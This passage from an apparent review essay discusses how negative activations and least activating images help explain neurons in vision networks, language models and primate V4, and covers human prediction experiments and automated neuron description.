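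Kong and colleagues also compared the top 1 per cent of these neurons with a much larger group of ordinary neurons, chosen so that removing their negative values raised perplexity by the same amount. Scores on grammar tests dropped sharply only when the negative values were removed from the top 1 per cent. On eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge, removing them from the larger group raised Llama's error rate by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for the top 1 per cent.

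Kong and colleagues studied a neuron in a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B, by looking for pairs of similar inputs to which it gave very different values. In eight of the top ten pairs, both values were negative, one much more so than the other. After the GELU, the very negative value was close to zero and the less negative one was still clearly negative, so the two remained distinguishable to the next layer.

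Gated units go further, because they can produce strongly negative outputs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe units that multiply two weighted sums of the same inputs:

output = Swish(g)·u

Here g is the gate, u is the other sum, and Swish is a smooth function much like the GELU. With g = 3, the output is about 5.7 if u = 2 and −5.7 if u = −2. A slightly negative gate gives the output the opposite sign to u, so g = −1 and u = 4 give about −1.1.

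Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of both the weights that produce u and the unit's outgoing weights makes every positive output of the unit negative but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. It is therefore arbitrary which end of a gated unit's range counts as high, and an explanation that shows only the top images covers only one arbitrarily chosen end.

Both papers studied language models. Many vision transformers also use GELUs, so the first step of the ReLU argument fails for them too, but finding out how much they rely on negative values would require the same kind of experiment.

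### Excitation and inhibition in the same image

Hamblin and colleagues propose studying inhibition with *maximally tense images*, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a unit at the same time. Suppose a banana unit has a bias of zero, a weight of +1 from a yellow-curve detector and a weight of −1 from a duck-head detector. Each detector's activation is either 0 or 5.

| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | After the ReLU, without the negative weight |
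|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duck's bill | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Duck's head, bill hidden | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The bill and the blank wall have the same activation, even before the ReLU, so no ranking by activation can separate them. They would differ only if the negative weight were removed, in which case the unit would respond to the bill as strongly as to a banana. The head with its bill hidden is the least activating image, but removing the negative weight would not change the unit's output for it. In this example, inhibition changes what the next layer receives only for the bill, which is the maximally tense image.

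In a real network, a researcher has to work out how much excitation and inhibition a unit receives. Hamblin and colleagues use the products of activations and gradients mentioned earlier, which they call attributions:

S = ∇f ⊙ h

Here h is the list of activations in an earlier layer, ∇f is the gradient of the unit's pre-ReLU activation f with respect to h, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. The positive entries of S add up to the total excitation E⁺, and the sizes of the negative entries add up to the total inhibition E⁻. A maximally tense image has large values of both.

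These sums explain the unit's activation only if E⁺ − E⁻ is close to f. If f is a plain weighted sum of the previous layer, f = w·h + b, the gradients are the weights, so E⁺ − E⁻ = f − b, where the bias b is the same for every image.

E⁺ − E⁻ can fail to match the output when it is calculated further back in the network. Hamblin and colleagues tested this on 20 randomly chosen class outputs in several networks, using the whole ImageNet validation set. E⁺ − E⁻ correlated almost perfectly with the outputs in most of the hidden layers, but much less well in very early layers and in the pixels. It also failed in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations and shifts them by a constant.

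A likely reason is that the attributions leave out constants, whose effect depends on which ReLUs are on. For f = ReLU(h − 2), an input of 3 gives f = 1 but an attribution of 3, while an input of 1 gives zero for both. The error is 2 in one case and 0 in the other, so it doesn't cancel out when comparing images. ResNet50 uses batch normalisation, so going back only one layer at a time would be safer for this network.

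Attributions also miss inhibition that doesn't come through negative weights. At the end of a classifier, for instance, a step called softmax turns the outputs into probabilities that add up to one, so raising one class's output lowers the probabilities of the others.

### Where a curve detector gets its inhibition

Hamblin and colleagues applied the method to mixed3b:379, the curve detector with opposing curves at its two ends. They plotted E⁺ against E⁻ for every image in the validation set and selected those that scored high on both. They also mapped where in each image the excitation and inhibition came from by summing the attributions at each position separately.

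In some of these images, one part contained a curve that excited the detector and another part contained a curve that inhibited it. These images are easy to understand because a viewer can see both curves. In other images, the excitation and inhibition came from the same place, because different feature maps in the earlier layer had opposite effects at that position. A heatmap doesn't help with these images, since it highlights the same patch for both.

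To separate the two influences, the researchers synthesised two images for each tense image, one reproducing the pattern of earlier activations that excites the unit and the other the pattern that inhibits it. They can start from random noise or from the original photograph. Starting from the photograph keeps its layout and makes the exciting or inhibiting parts more pronounced. They made such images for 20 units in each of five layers and confirmed that the images raised or lowered the units' activations as intended. This did not test whether viewers can interpret the images correctly.

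The *attribution atlas* extends this from single images to an overview of everything that excites or inhibits a unit. Hamblin and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Calculate S for 100,000 ImageNet training images and keep the 10,000 with the largest attributions overall.
2. Arrange these images on a flat map so that images with similar attributions are close together, whatever they look like.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the attributions in each square.
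4. Synthesise one small picture for each square, showing both what excites and what inhibits the unit there.
5. Run each picture through the network and colour its border by the unit's activation.

Neighbouring pictures on the map excite or inhibit the unit for similar reasons, and the tense regions lie where exciting and inhibiting patterns meet. For mixed3b:9, an image synthesised to lower the activation suggested that coarse, blurry patterns inhibit the unit. The atlas shows that this inhibition keeps the unit's response moderate when such patterns occur together with features that excite it. A row of least activating images would show the blurry patterns but not these combinations.

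### Inhibition caused by shared storage

The main difficulty with this approach is superposition. When features share units, a later unit needs negative weights just to separate those features. The later unit can then receive large excitation and inhibition from something unrelated to its own feature.

Three features stored in two units show how. Let a car produce the activations (5, 0), a tree (0, 5) and a dog (5, 5). The next layer can recover all three:

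car = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

tree = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

dog = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 5)

A dog gives the car unit an excitation of 5 and an inhibition of 5, the same values the duck's bill gives the banana unit. The duck's bill excites the banana unit because it looks like a banana. A dog doesn't look like a car, and excites the car unit only because the network stores the two in overlapping places. This scheme works as long as the features appear one at a time, but a car and a tree together produce the same two values as a dog, so the next layer processes them as a dog.

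Hamblin and colleagues showed that trained networks develop the same pattern. They first trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. With twelve hidden units, two for each input, each input excited only its own output and had no effect on the other five. With ten, eight or six hidden units, each input also excited and inhibited other outputs. The inhibition roughly cancelled or outweighed the excitation, so the networks still gave the right answers when only one input was active.

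The absolute value needs no inhibition when there are enough hidden units, so all the inhibition in the smaller networks came from sharing. The researchers chose a second task, exclusive or (XOR), because it needs inhibition anyway. XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Without negative weights, increasing an input to a ReLU network could never lower its output, but XOR has to fall from 1 to 0 when the second input switches on. One solution is:

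XOR = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

When both inputs are 1, the first term contributes an excitation of 2 and the second an inhibition of 2. Maximally tense images are meant to reveal this useful kind of tension, which appeared in the trained network with twelve hidden units. But with fewer hidden units, the unrelated outputs also received large excitation and inhibition. A researcher couldn't tell from the attributions alone which inhibition belonged to the task and which came from sharing.

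Both kinds of inhibition matter for predicting what the unit does, because removing the negative weight in either case would make the unit respond to the wrong thing. But mentioning the inhibition in a description of the unit's feature can be misleading. "Cars, but not dogs" suggests that the network has learned a contrast between cars and dogs, when it has only stored them in the same units.

### How often tense images repeat across units

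In a large network nobody knows in advance which features are relevant to a unit, so Hamblin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of superposition. If a feature shares units with many others, images of it should excite and inhibit many unrelated units in the next layer. The researchers therefore took 20 units from a layer of InceptionV1, listed the top images for each and measured how much the lists overlapped:

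U = (number of different images on all lists) / (number of units × images per list)

With 20 units and 100 images per list, there are 2,000 places to fill. If 500 different images fill them, U is 0.25. U is 1 if no image appears twice, and 0.05 if all 20 lists are identical.

U stayed close to 1 in every layer for lists of the most activating images, but fell substantially in the deeper layers for lists of the images with the largest total attributions. The images that appeared on most of the lists showed a single obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. Hamblin and colleagues take this as a sign of superposition, since an image with one prominent subject shouldn't be relevant to so many units.

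However, total attribution ignores signs. One layer back, it equals |w₁|h₁ + |w₂|h₂ + … when the earlier activations are never negative, so any image that produces a lot of activity in the earlier layer will score highly for almost every unit. For example, suppose two images have earlier activations of (4, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and three units have weights (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). The first image has a total attribution of 7 for all three units and the second has 2, yet the second image activates the first two units more. The three units' lists based on attribution would be identical even without superposition.

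The fall with depth may also have a more ordinary cause. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a dog's face could be relevant to many units in a late layer. Shuffling each unit's weights and measuring U again would show how much of the overlap comes from overall activity. Until someone does this, the toy networks are better evidence than the uniqueness measure. They show that superposition can look like useful inhibition, but not how often this happens in InceptionV1.

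### Pairing features in V4

When a V4 neuron is suppressed below its baseline, the change reaches other neurons, so inhibition may have uses in the cortex that it can't have in a ReLU unit. The inhibition could still be unspecific, with inhibitory cells damping all their neighbours equally. Franke et al. argue that this isn't the whole explanation, because the images that suppress a neuron share features. They also cite wiring studies in mice and flies, in which particular types of inhibitory cell connect to particular groups of excitatory cells. Their own recordings don't show which cells cause the suppression.

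Physiologists have long used something like maximally tense images to study inhibition. A V1 neuron's response to stripes at its preferred orientation drops when they overlay a second set at right angles. Neither V4 study did the equivalent with natural images, for example by combining a neuron's most and least activating features in one picture.

Gondur and colleagues instead asked which kind of artificial unit best predicts V4 neurons. They took activations from a middle layer of ResNet50 and fitted a weighted sum of them to each neuron's responses. They used three versions of the same activations:

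- *Post-ReLU*, which keeps only each unit's high end, gave the best predictions.
- *Pre-ReLU*, which keeps both ends, came second.
- *Sign-flipped*, which reverses the sign before applying the ReLU and so keeps only the low end, was the worst.

It seems odd that throwing away half of each unit's range should help, especially since V4 neurons have two tails themselves. The explanation that Gondur and colleagues give is that ResNet50 units and V4 neurons pair their features differently. Suppose a V4 neuron responds to curves and is suppressed by stripes. One ResNet50 unit has curves at its high end and fur at its low end, and another has stripes at its high end and sky at its low end. With post-ReLU activations, the prediction can be

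response = baseline + ReLU(curve unit) − ReLU(stripe unit)

which contains neither fur nor sky. A weighted sum of the pre-ReLU values can't leave them out. It would predict suppression by fur and excitation by sky, and the neuron may respond to neither.

The researchers then added a step that mixes the pre-ReLU units with one another and applies a ReLU to the mixtures before taking the weighted sum. This predicted V4 responses better than either ordinary method. Starting from post-ReLU activations worked about equally well, and the pattern held for AlexNet, VGG-19 and a second version of ResNet50.

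The improvement fits the idea of mismatched pairs but isn't strong evidence for it, because the extra step also adds about a million adjustable weights and another nonlinear stage. The poor result for the sign-flipped units is more informative. These units also go through a ReLU, so the nonlinearity alone can't explain why the post-ReLU units do better. The features at the low end of ResNet50's units seem less similar to what V4 neurons respond to than the features at the high end.

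### How many neurons a second tail saves

If each neuron's response rises for one feature and falls for another, a population might need fewer neurons. Gondur and colleagues tested this by training a network to recognise objects in Caltech-101, a standard set of photographs, from the responses of their V4 model neurons. In separate conditions, the network received the full responses, only the part above a threshold, only the part below it, or a random mixture of the two parts.

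Full responses gave by far the best accuracy for a given number of neurons. The researchers then calculated how many neurons with only a high end it took to match a population with full responses:

compression ratio = (high-end-only neurons needed) / (full neurons needed)

Fifty full V4 model neurons did as well as about 125 with only their high ends, a ratio of 2.5. For pre-ReLU units from ResNet50, the ratio was 1.6. Gondur and colleagues conclude that the low end roughly doubles what a V4 population can represent, and that the low end of the artificial units is not informative about objects.

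The second conclusion goes too far. A ratio of 1 would mean that the low end was useless, and 1.6 means that a network without it would need 60 per cent more units. ResNet50's ReLUs therefore seem to discard information that could have helped with recognition. But the network was trained with the ReLUs in place, so training never rewarded useful features at the low end. The grammar results from language models suggest that networks use negative values when the activation function lets them through.

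The ratio of 2.5 also depends on using a model's predicted responses. A real neuron's firing varies between presentations of the same image, and if its baseline is low, "suppressed" and "unaffected" may differ by only a spike or two. Some of the information at the low end would then be hard for other neurons to detect.

### The information argument and its price

Franke et al. give a more general reason why two-sided responses could be useful. They describe what a neuron's response r tells other neurons about an image x by the mutual information:

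I(x; r) = H(r) − H(r|x)

The entropy H(r) measures how much the neuron's responses vary across images. It is highest when the neuron fires at many different rates about equally often. H(r|x) measures noise, which is how much the response varies when the same image is repeated. A neuron is informative if its responses differ between images but are consistent for each one.

A noiseless neuron that fires strongly to 10 per cent of images and stays silent for the rest carries 0.47 bits of information per image. If a second feature suppresses it below a raised baseline in another 10 per cent of images, leaving 80 per cent at that baseline, the neuron carries 0.92 bits, almost twice as much.

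The gain depends on several conditions:

- *The suppressing feature has to be common enough.* If it appears in only one image in a thousand, the information is 0.48 bits, barely more than without it.
- *The two features must not always occur together.* If they did, and cancelled each other out, the neuron would never leave its baseline and would carry no information. Franke et al. say that the features should occur independently. In this example, features that never occur together do slightly better, with 0.92 bits against 0.86 for independent ones.
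- *Suppression has to be reliable.* If noise makes a suppressed response indistinguishable from the baseline, the information falls back to 0.47 bits.

The raised baseline also uses more energy, because the neuron fires more often. Suppose the one-sided neuron fires 30 spikes per second to its preferred images and none otherwise, for an average of 3. A two-sided neuron that fires 0, 15 or 30 spikes per second would average 15, carrying twice the information with five times as many spikes. Two one-sided neurons, one for each feature, could carry at least as much information with a combined average of 6 spikes per second. Two-sided responses therefore save neurons rather than energy, which is also how Gondur and colleagues describe the trade-off.

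Franke et al. suggest that the population may limit the energy it uses, because an image that excites some neurons suppresses others. Total activity would then rise little with each new image, but the neurons would still have to maintain their baselines. They present this argument as a hypothesis and did not measure the information the neurons carry. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why many neurons in the same areas are sparse and almost silent at rest. A mixture of sparse neurons and neurons with raised baselines would make sense if some features are common enough to justify a raised baseline and others are too rare.

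## Do least activating images help people and models predict a neuron?

A good explanation of a neuron should help someone predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. To test this, researchers show people some reference images for a neuron, then two new images, and ask which of the two activates it more. Someone who guesses will be right half the time. To find out what the least activating images add, researchers can compare people who see only the most activating images with people who also see the least activating ones. Two research groups made this comparison for artificial units and got different results.

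### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran what they believe was the first test of how well people can predict units inside a network, rather than its final output. They used feature maps from InceptionV1. In a typical trial, the participant saw nine of a map's least activating images on the left, nine of its most activating images on the right and two new photographs in the middle. The participant picked the photograph they thought would also activate the map strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3 and then saw the right answer. Nearly every trial in a block used a different map, so participants could use the feedback to improve their general strategy but learned little from it about any one map.

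Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 maps from nine layers. They were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs as reference images and 82 per cent with synthesised images, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance.

In this experiment, every display with reference images included the least activating ones, so the 92 per cent figure doesn't show how well people can predict a map from its most activating images alone.

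The researchers ranked the photographs by each map's average activation before the ReLU, which avoids ties at zero. They noticed clear contrasts in the maps that every participant got right, such as dogs versus humans, food versus cats, or round versus angular shapes. Other maps were more confusing. For one map in mixed4a, both the most and least activating synthesised images contained eyes, so a photograph of a frog resembled both sets, but eight of the ten participants still chose correctly.

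In interviews afterwards, three participants said that the least activating images had been important to their decisions. Some said that when they could tell which photograph belonged with these images, they chose the other one.

### One end or both

These comments led Borowski and colleagues to run a second experiment with 23 people, including 13 without expertise in neural networks, and 80 feature maps. Each display showed either the most activating images alone or both the most and least activating images, with either one or nine images of each kind. Each participant completed 20 trials with each of these four types of display using photographs, and another 20 with each using synthesised images.

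Participants were right 73 per cent of the time with a single most activating photograph, and 91 per cent with nine most and nine least activating photographs. With synthesised images, the figures were about 64 and 72 per cent. The largest display differed from the smallest in both the number of images and the presence of least activating ones, so the 18-point gain for photographs can't be credited to the least activating images alone. For the comparisons in between, Borowski and colleagues report that adding least activating images and adding more images each tended to help, especially with photographs.

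Adding the least activating images also doubled the number of images on the screen. Someone who saw nine images from each end had 18 to learn from, while someone who saw only the most activating images had at most nine. A fairer comparison would have given the second person 18 of the most activating images.

### Matching instead of understanding

The exclusion strategy raises a more serious problem. Borowski and colleagues always took the wrong answer from the 20 least activating of 50,000 photographs, and the low-end reference photographs ranked nearly as low. If a map's least activating images share a feature, the wrong answer probably has that feature too. A participant could then reject it because it looks like the images on the left, without knowing what the images on the right have in common. This is an inference from the design, because the experiment did not separate the two strategies,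 but it fits what some participants said they did.

A simple model shows how much matching could help. Suppose a participant notices that the right answer resembles the high-end images with probability p, and that the wrong answer resembles the low-end images with probability q. If they notice neither, they guess. If the two events are independent, then:

accuracy = 1 − ½(1 − p)(1 − q)

Without low-end images, q is 0, and a p of 0.46 gives the 73 per cent accuracy that people achieved with one photograph. If a low-end photograph is just as easy to match, q is also 0.46 and accuracy rises to 85 per cent, even though the participant knows no more about the preferred feature. If the wrong answer came from the middle of the ranking, it would probably not resemble the low-end images, and trying to match it to them would add almost nothing to accuracy.

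People can use matching at the high end too. On the project's website, Borowski and colleagues say that participants are really judging which of the two middle images is more similar to the ones on the right. In the paper, they reply that these explanations are meant to account for how a network responds to natural images, so it is fair if natural examples have an advantage. A similar defence applies to the low end, since someone who can recognise a strongly inhibiting image has learned something true about the unit. But most photographs in a dataset are at neither end. Borowski and colleagues planned to follow up with pairs of images whose activations are closer together.

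### Hiding part of the same photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made matching much harder by using two copies of the same photograph. They chose a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy, placing it to keep the activation as high as possible in one and as low as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Because the copies differed only in where the square was, general resemblance to the reference images was little help, and participants had to work out which part of the photograph activated the unit.

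The researchers recruited 323 people online and showed each person one type of reference display or none. People without reference images were right 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they guessed that the unit responded to the main object. People with reference images were right 66 to 68 per cent of the time, whether they saw photographs, synthesised images, a mixture, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch.

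A gain of about seven points is small compared with the gain in the first test, where photographs raised accuracy from near chance to 92 per cent. The online setting is unlikely to explain the difference, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of the first test online and again found photographs more helpful than synthesised images. The smaller gain supports the suspicion that people in the first test relied heavily on resemblance between whole images. But the second task is also harder in other ways, since covering different parts of a photograph may change a unit's activation only slightly.

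This experiment used only highly activating images as references, so it provides no direct evidence about whether least activating images help. The same task would be well suited to testing this, though. Suppose a photograph shows a banana next to a duck, and the duck's head inhibits a banana unit. Covering the duck's head would raise the unit's activation. Someone who has seen only bananas as reference images has no reason to expect this, but someone who has also seen the least activating images might.

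In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Klein and Brendel later asked participants to match five sets of natural images instead of choosing between two. Their experiment also concerned images synthesised to excite a unit, so it doesn't show whether least activating images help.

### Predicting V4 neurons and ResNet50 units

Gondur and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison between the two ends. They asked volunteer scientists to predict ten V4 model neurons and ten units from a middle layer of ResNet50, all chosen at random. (They had first tried real V4 neurons, but the recorded responses were too noisy.) Each task consisted of 100 pairs of images for one neuron or unit, and participants saw one of four sets of reference images beforehand:

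- 36 most activating images
- 36 least activating images
- 18 of each
- no images

Because the total stayed at 36, people who saw both ends had no advantage in the number of images.

The researchers also chose the pairs differently. They sorted possible pairs into five groups by the difference between the two responses, from about 0.1 to about 0.5 in the model's units, and took 20 pairs from each group. Few of these pairs would have one image from each extreme, so the wrong answer would seldom closely resemble the least activating reference images. The matching objection is therefore much weaker here.

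For the V4 model neurons, average accuracy was 80.5 per cent. People did best after seeing both the most and least activating images. Seeing 36 images of only one kind was no more helpful than seeing none. For the ResNet50 units, people did about equally well with both kinds and with only the most activating images, and worse with only the least activating images.

V4 neurons' most activating images were no help by themselves, probably because people learned a lot from feedback. After each pair, they saw which image had the higher response, so by the end of a task they had seen 100 examples with the answer for the same neuron, even in the condition without reference images. The same ten neurons also appeared in all four conditions, so anyone who completed every task would have worked on each neuron four times. Unless the order varied between people, some of what they learned could have carried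 over from one condition to the next.

Seeing both the most and least activating images may have helped because the least activating ones show which properties of the most activating ones are irrelevant. If a neuron responds to red and most of its top images show red flowers outdoors, a viewer can't tell from those images alone whether it responds to red, flowers or outdoor scenes. If its least activating images show green plants outdoors, the outdoor setting becomes an unlikely explanation. A viewer who saw only the least activating images couldn't tell which of the many properties missing from them the neuron responds to.

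Gondur and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the same task, and it can make this kind of comparison. It describes images A and B by lists of properties f_A and f_B and calculates:

x = (f_A − f_B) / ‖f_A − f_B‖₂

It picks A if w·x is positive, where w is a list of weights, and adjusts the weights after each trial in proportion to its error. If reference images are available, they set the starting weights. In the example above, if the most activating images scored 0.9 for red and 0.8 for outdoors, and the least activating ones scored 0.1 and 0.8, subtracting the second pair of scores from the first would give starting weights of 0.8 and 0.

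The classifier's results were closer to the human results when it used the 34 interpretable properties from the overlap test on V4 neurons than when it used 512 numbers from CLIP. Gondur and colleagues take this as evidence that people relied on properties they could recognise. However, 34 weights are also easier to learn than 512 from 100 trials, which may explain part of the difference.

If least activating images help by ruling out irrelevant properties, ordinary images might help in the same way. Random outdoor photographs, for example, would also suggest that being outdoors isn't enough to activate the neuron. Neither human experiment tested the most activating images together with random or non-activating ones. The V4 result shows that contrast is useful, but we don't know how much of the benefit depends on images that suppress the neuron.

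### Training a network on the extremes

Similarly, Gondur and colleagues asked which images a network should learn from to predict a neuron's responses to other images. They used all 219 V4 model neurons as teachers. For each one, they trained a new five-layer network, the student, on 1,000 to 10,000 images and the teacher's responses to them. They then measured how well the student predicted the teacher's responses to 10,000 random images it had not seen.

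The training images came from a pool of 500,000. Some students received only the most activating images, some only the least activating, some an equal mix of the two, and some a random selection. Others received images with near-median activation, or images synthesised to maximise and minimise activation. The researchers replaced a tenth of the images in each non-random set with random ones to make the sets less one-sided.

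With fewer than about 5,000 training images, student models trained on both the most and least activating images predicted V4 model neurons better than those trained on random images. Students trained on only one extreme did worse than the random group, and images near the median were also a poor choice. Choosing the extremes from a million images instead of 500,000 improved the results. Synthesised images did badly, which Gondur and colleagues attribute to their lack of variety and their distance from natural images. With enough training images, random selection did best, as expected when the test images are also random.

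A textbook result in statistics suggests why the two ends work well together. Suppose a neuron's response rises in a straight line with the strength x of one feature. If the noise in the responses has variance σ², the variance of the estimated slope is:

σ² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of x over the training images. The estimate is therefore more precise when the images are spread further apart. The table compares four sets of 100 images, with x measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average.

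| Training images | Variance of the estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Half at +3, half at −3 | σ²/900 |
| Half at +3, half at 0 | σ²/225 |
| Random | σ²/100 |
| All near +3, with a standard deviation of 0.3 | σ²/9 |

In this model, as in the V4 results, images from both ends work best, followed by random images and then images from one end. The model also predicts that a mixture of high-end and ordinary images would work better than random images, although Gondur and colleagues did not train students on an equal mixture of the two. The model is only a rough guide because V4 neurons respond to many features, and do so nonlinearly. Extreme images also can't show how the response changes between the extremes, which helps explain why random images eventually work better.

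### The dog detector

For the 219 ResNet50 units, each student learned from 2,000 images. Students that learned only from the most activating images did better than those that learned from random ones. This makes sense because post-ReLU units respond strongly to only a few images. If a unit responds to dogs and one image in a hundred contains a dog, 2,000 random images will include only about 20 with dogs.

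However, adding the least activating images produced another substantial improvement, even for post-ReLU units. The pattern was similar before the ReLU, and it persisted when the researchers varied the threshold, up to a level that set a unit's activation to zero for 95 per cent of images. At that level, 475,000 images in a pool of 500,000 would tie at zero, unless the researchers ranked them by their values before the threshold.

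Gondur and colleagues explain the improvement using a dog detector. A student that sees only dogs may learn how the response varies with breed, size or fur, but never has to learn what separates dogs from cats, aeroplanes or fruit. Suppose the unit's response to a dog is 5 + 0.5s, where s is the dog's size relative to the average, and its response to anything else is 0. A student trained only on dogs could fit its training images perfectly by using a baseline of 5 for every image, and then predict a response of about 5 to an aeroplane. It needs images of other things to correct this mistake.

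Those examples could be cats, aeroplanes or fruit. They are useful to the student because they produce no response, and they don't have to share a feature or be the opposite of a dog. The random images that made up a tenth of the high-end set would already have provided some such examples, which may be one reason that set did fairly well. Researchers could test whether strongly inhibiting images are especially useful by comparing training on half high-end and half low-end images with training on half high-end and half random images.

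People may not benefit from least activating images because they already know that an aeroplane isn't a dog. Someone who sees 18 photographs of dogs can form the idea "dog" and apply it to new images, and they learn little from 18 more photographs of unrelated things. The student model starts with random weights, so it has no concept of a dog. It also receives many more examples than a person does, along with the neuron's exact response to each one.

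The two experiments measured success differently as well. A person only has to put two images in the right order, while the researchers scored the student by R², which depends on the size of its errors:

R² = 1 − Σ(rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)² / Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²

Here rᵢ is the true response to an image, r̂ᵢ is the predicted response and r̄ is the average true response. Suppose the true responses to an aeroplane and a dog are 0 and 5, and the predictions are 4 and 5. The predictions rank the images correctly, so they would count as a correct answer in the human task. But R² is −0.28, which is worse than predicting the average for both images. Low-end examples could therefore greatly improve a student's score by correcting its predictions for ordinary images, but make little difference to a person who already ranks the images correctly.

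### Why the human results differ

Borowski and colleagues found that least activating images tended to help people predict artificial units, while Gondur and colleagues found no extra benefit for ResNet50 units. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | InceptionV1 experiment | ResNet50 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reference images | Low-end images added to the high-end ones | Low-end images replaced half of the high-end ones |
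| Wrong answer | One of the 20 least activating images | The image with the lower response, usually not from the low end |
| Feedback | Mostly on different maps | On 100 pairs for the same unit |
| Layers | Five, from mixed3a to mixed5b | One middle layer |

The source of the wrong answer is probably the most important difference, because it let people in the InceptionV1 experiment benefit from matching. The change in the number of high-end images also affects how to interpret the ResNet50 result. People who saw 18 high-end and 18 low-end images did as well as people who saw 36 high-end images, so the low-end images were about as useful as 18 more high-end ones. Either addition may have helped very little, but the experiment doesn't show that people did equally well with only 18 high-end images.

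The ReLU could also be responsible. Borowski and colleagues ranked images by pre-ReLU activation, but Gondur and colleagues do not specify which values they used for the ResNet50 units in the human experiment. If they used post-ReLU activations, many of the images may have tied at zero, and people would be unlikely to find anything useful in them. Gondur and colleagues conclude that the units' least activating images have no obvious features that people can interpret. This conclusion would be much stronger if the images came from a pre-ReLU ranking.

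The V4 model neurons do not have this problem, since their responses usually have two tails. The V4 experiment is also the best evidence that the low end can help people, because it kept the number of reference images constant and seldom offered a wrong answer from the low end. But it covers only ten model neurons, and people made predictions about these models rather than the real neurons.

An experiment to settle the question for artificial units could use pre-ReLU rankings and give every participant the same number of reference images. One group would see only the most activating images, a second would see the most and least activating images, and a third would see the most activating images and non-activating ones. The two new photographs in each trial would come from the unit's whole activation range. Each trial would use a different unit so that participants couldn't learn a unit from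 feedback. If the second group did better than the third, the advantage would have to come from something specific to the least activating images. The experimenters could then check whether the advantage remained without the test pairs that contained an image from the low end of the range.

### Prototypes and criticisms

The idea of showing people more than typical examples is older than these experiments. Borowski and colleagues cite *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) for the suggestion that negative examples improve people's understanding of a dataset. In that paper, a *prototype* is a typical example, and a *criticism* is an example that the prototypes represent poorly.

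A neuron's most activating images are something like prototypes, but its least activating images are not necessarily criticisms. If a viewer sees bananas in the most activating images and concludes that the neuron detects bananas, a photograph of snow among the least activating images is consistent with that conclusion. A useful criticism would be an image for which the viewer's prediction is wrong, such as a yellow, curved duck's bill that doesn't activate the neuron, or an image without a banana that activates it strongly.

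The duck's bill would be somewhere in the middle of the ranking, so neither a row of top images nor a row of bottom images would include it. Researchers could find criticisms by asking people to predict a unit's activation for images from the whole range, then showing them the images on which they made the largest errors. These images would depend on what the person already understood, so the best criticisms for a beginner might differ from the best ones for someone who had studied the unit for an hour.

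## Low-end and non-activating images in written descriptions of neurons

Explaining neurons by looking at their images one at a time takes too long for a whole network. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an expert described 100 neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 8B from text excerpts that produced extreme activations. The expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron, so describing all 458,752 neurons would take almost 14 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have AI models write the descriptions and test them automatically. This cost Choi and colleagues about five cents per neuron.

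Most of these systems start from a neuron's most activating examples. Some also use examples that don't activate the neuron, though often not the least activating ones.

### How a neuron gets a description

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in 2023, covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. Its method had three steps:

1. Select text excerpts that strongly activate the neuron.
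2. Show them to a language model, the *explainer*, and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give only the description to a second model, the *simulator*, and have it predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts.

GPT-4 played both roles. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activations, usually by their correlation:

ρ = (1/N) Σ ŝᵢâᵢ

Here ŝᵢ and âᵢ are the predicted and real activations on example i, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect description scores 1, and an uninformative one scores about 0.

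Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, adapted this test to images. Their simulator is SigLIP, a model that estimates how likely it is that a phrase fits an image. For the description "dog", the predicted activation is the estimated probability that the image contains a dog. They recommend using different models as explainer and simulator, because a model that misunderstands a word when writing a description would misunderstand it the same way when testing the description.

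A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature in a language model that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad. It has high *recall* because it covers all the cases that activate the feature, but low *precision* because many of the cases it covers don't. The description "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". EleutherAI points out that correlation scoring favours broad descriptions, since a simulator that predicts activation at every "stop" can still get a high score.

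A neuron's most activating images can show that a description is too narrow, because some of them won't fit it, but a description that is too broad will fit them as well as an accurate one.

### From "dog" to "dog indoors"

Suppose a unit's top images all show dogs in living rooms and kitchens. At least five descriptions fit every image: "animal", "pet", "dog", "indoor scene" and "dog indoors". An image that doesn't activate the unit is evidence against any description that fits that image.

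| Image that doesn't activate the unit | Descriptions it counts against |
|---|---|
| Empty beach | None |
| Empty kitchen | Indoor scene |
| Cat on a sofa | Animal, pet, indoor scene |
| Dog on a beach | Animal, pet, dog |

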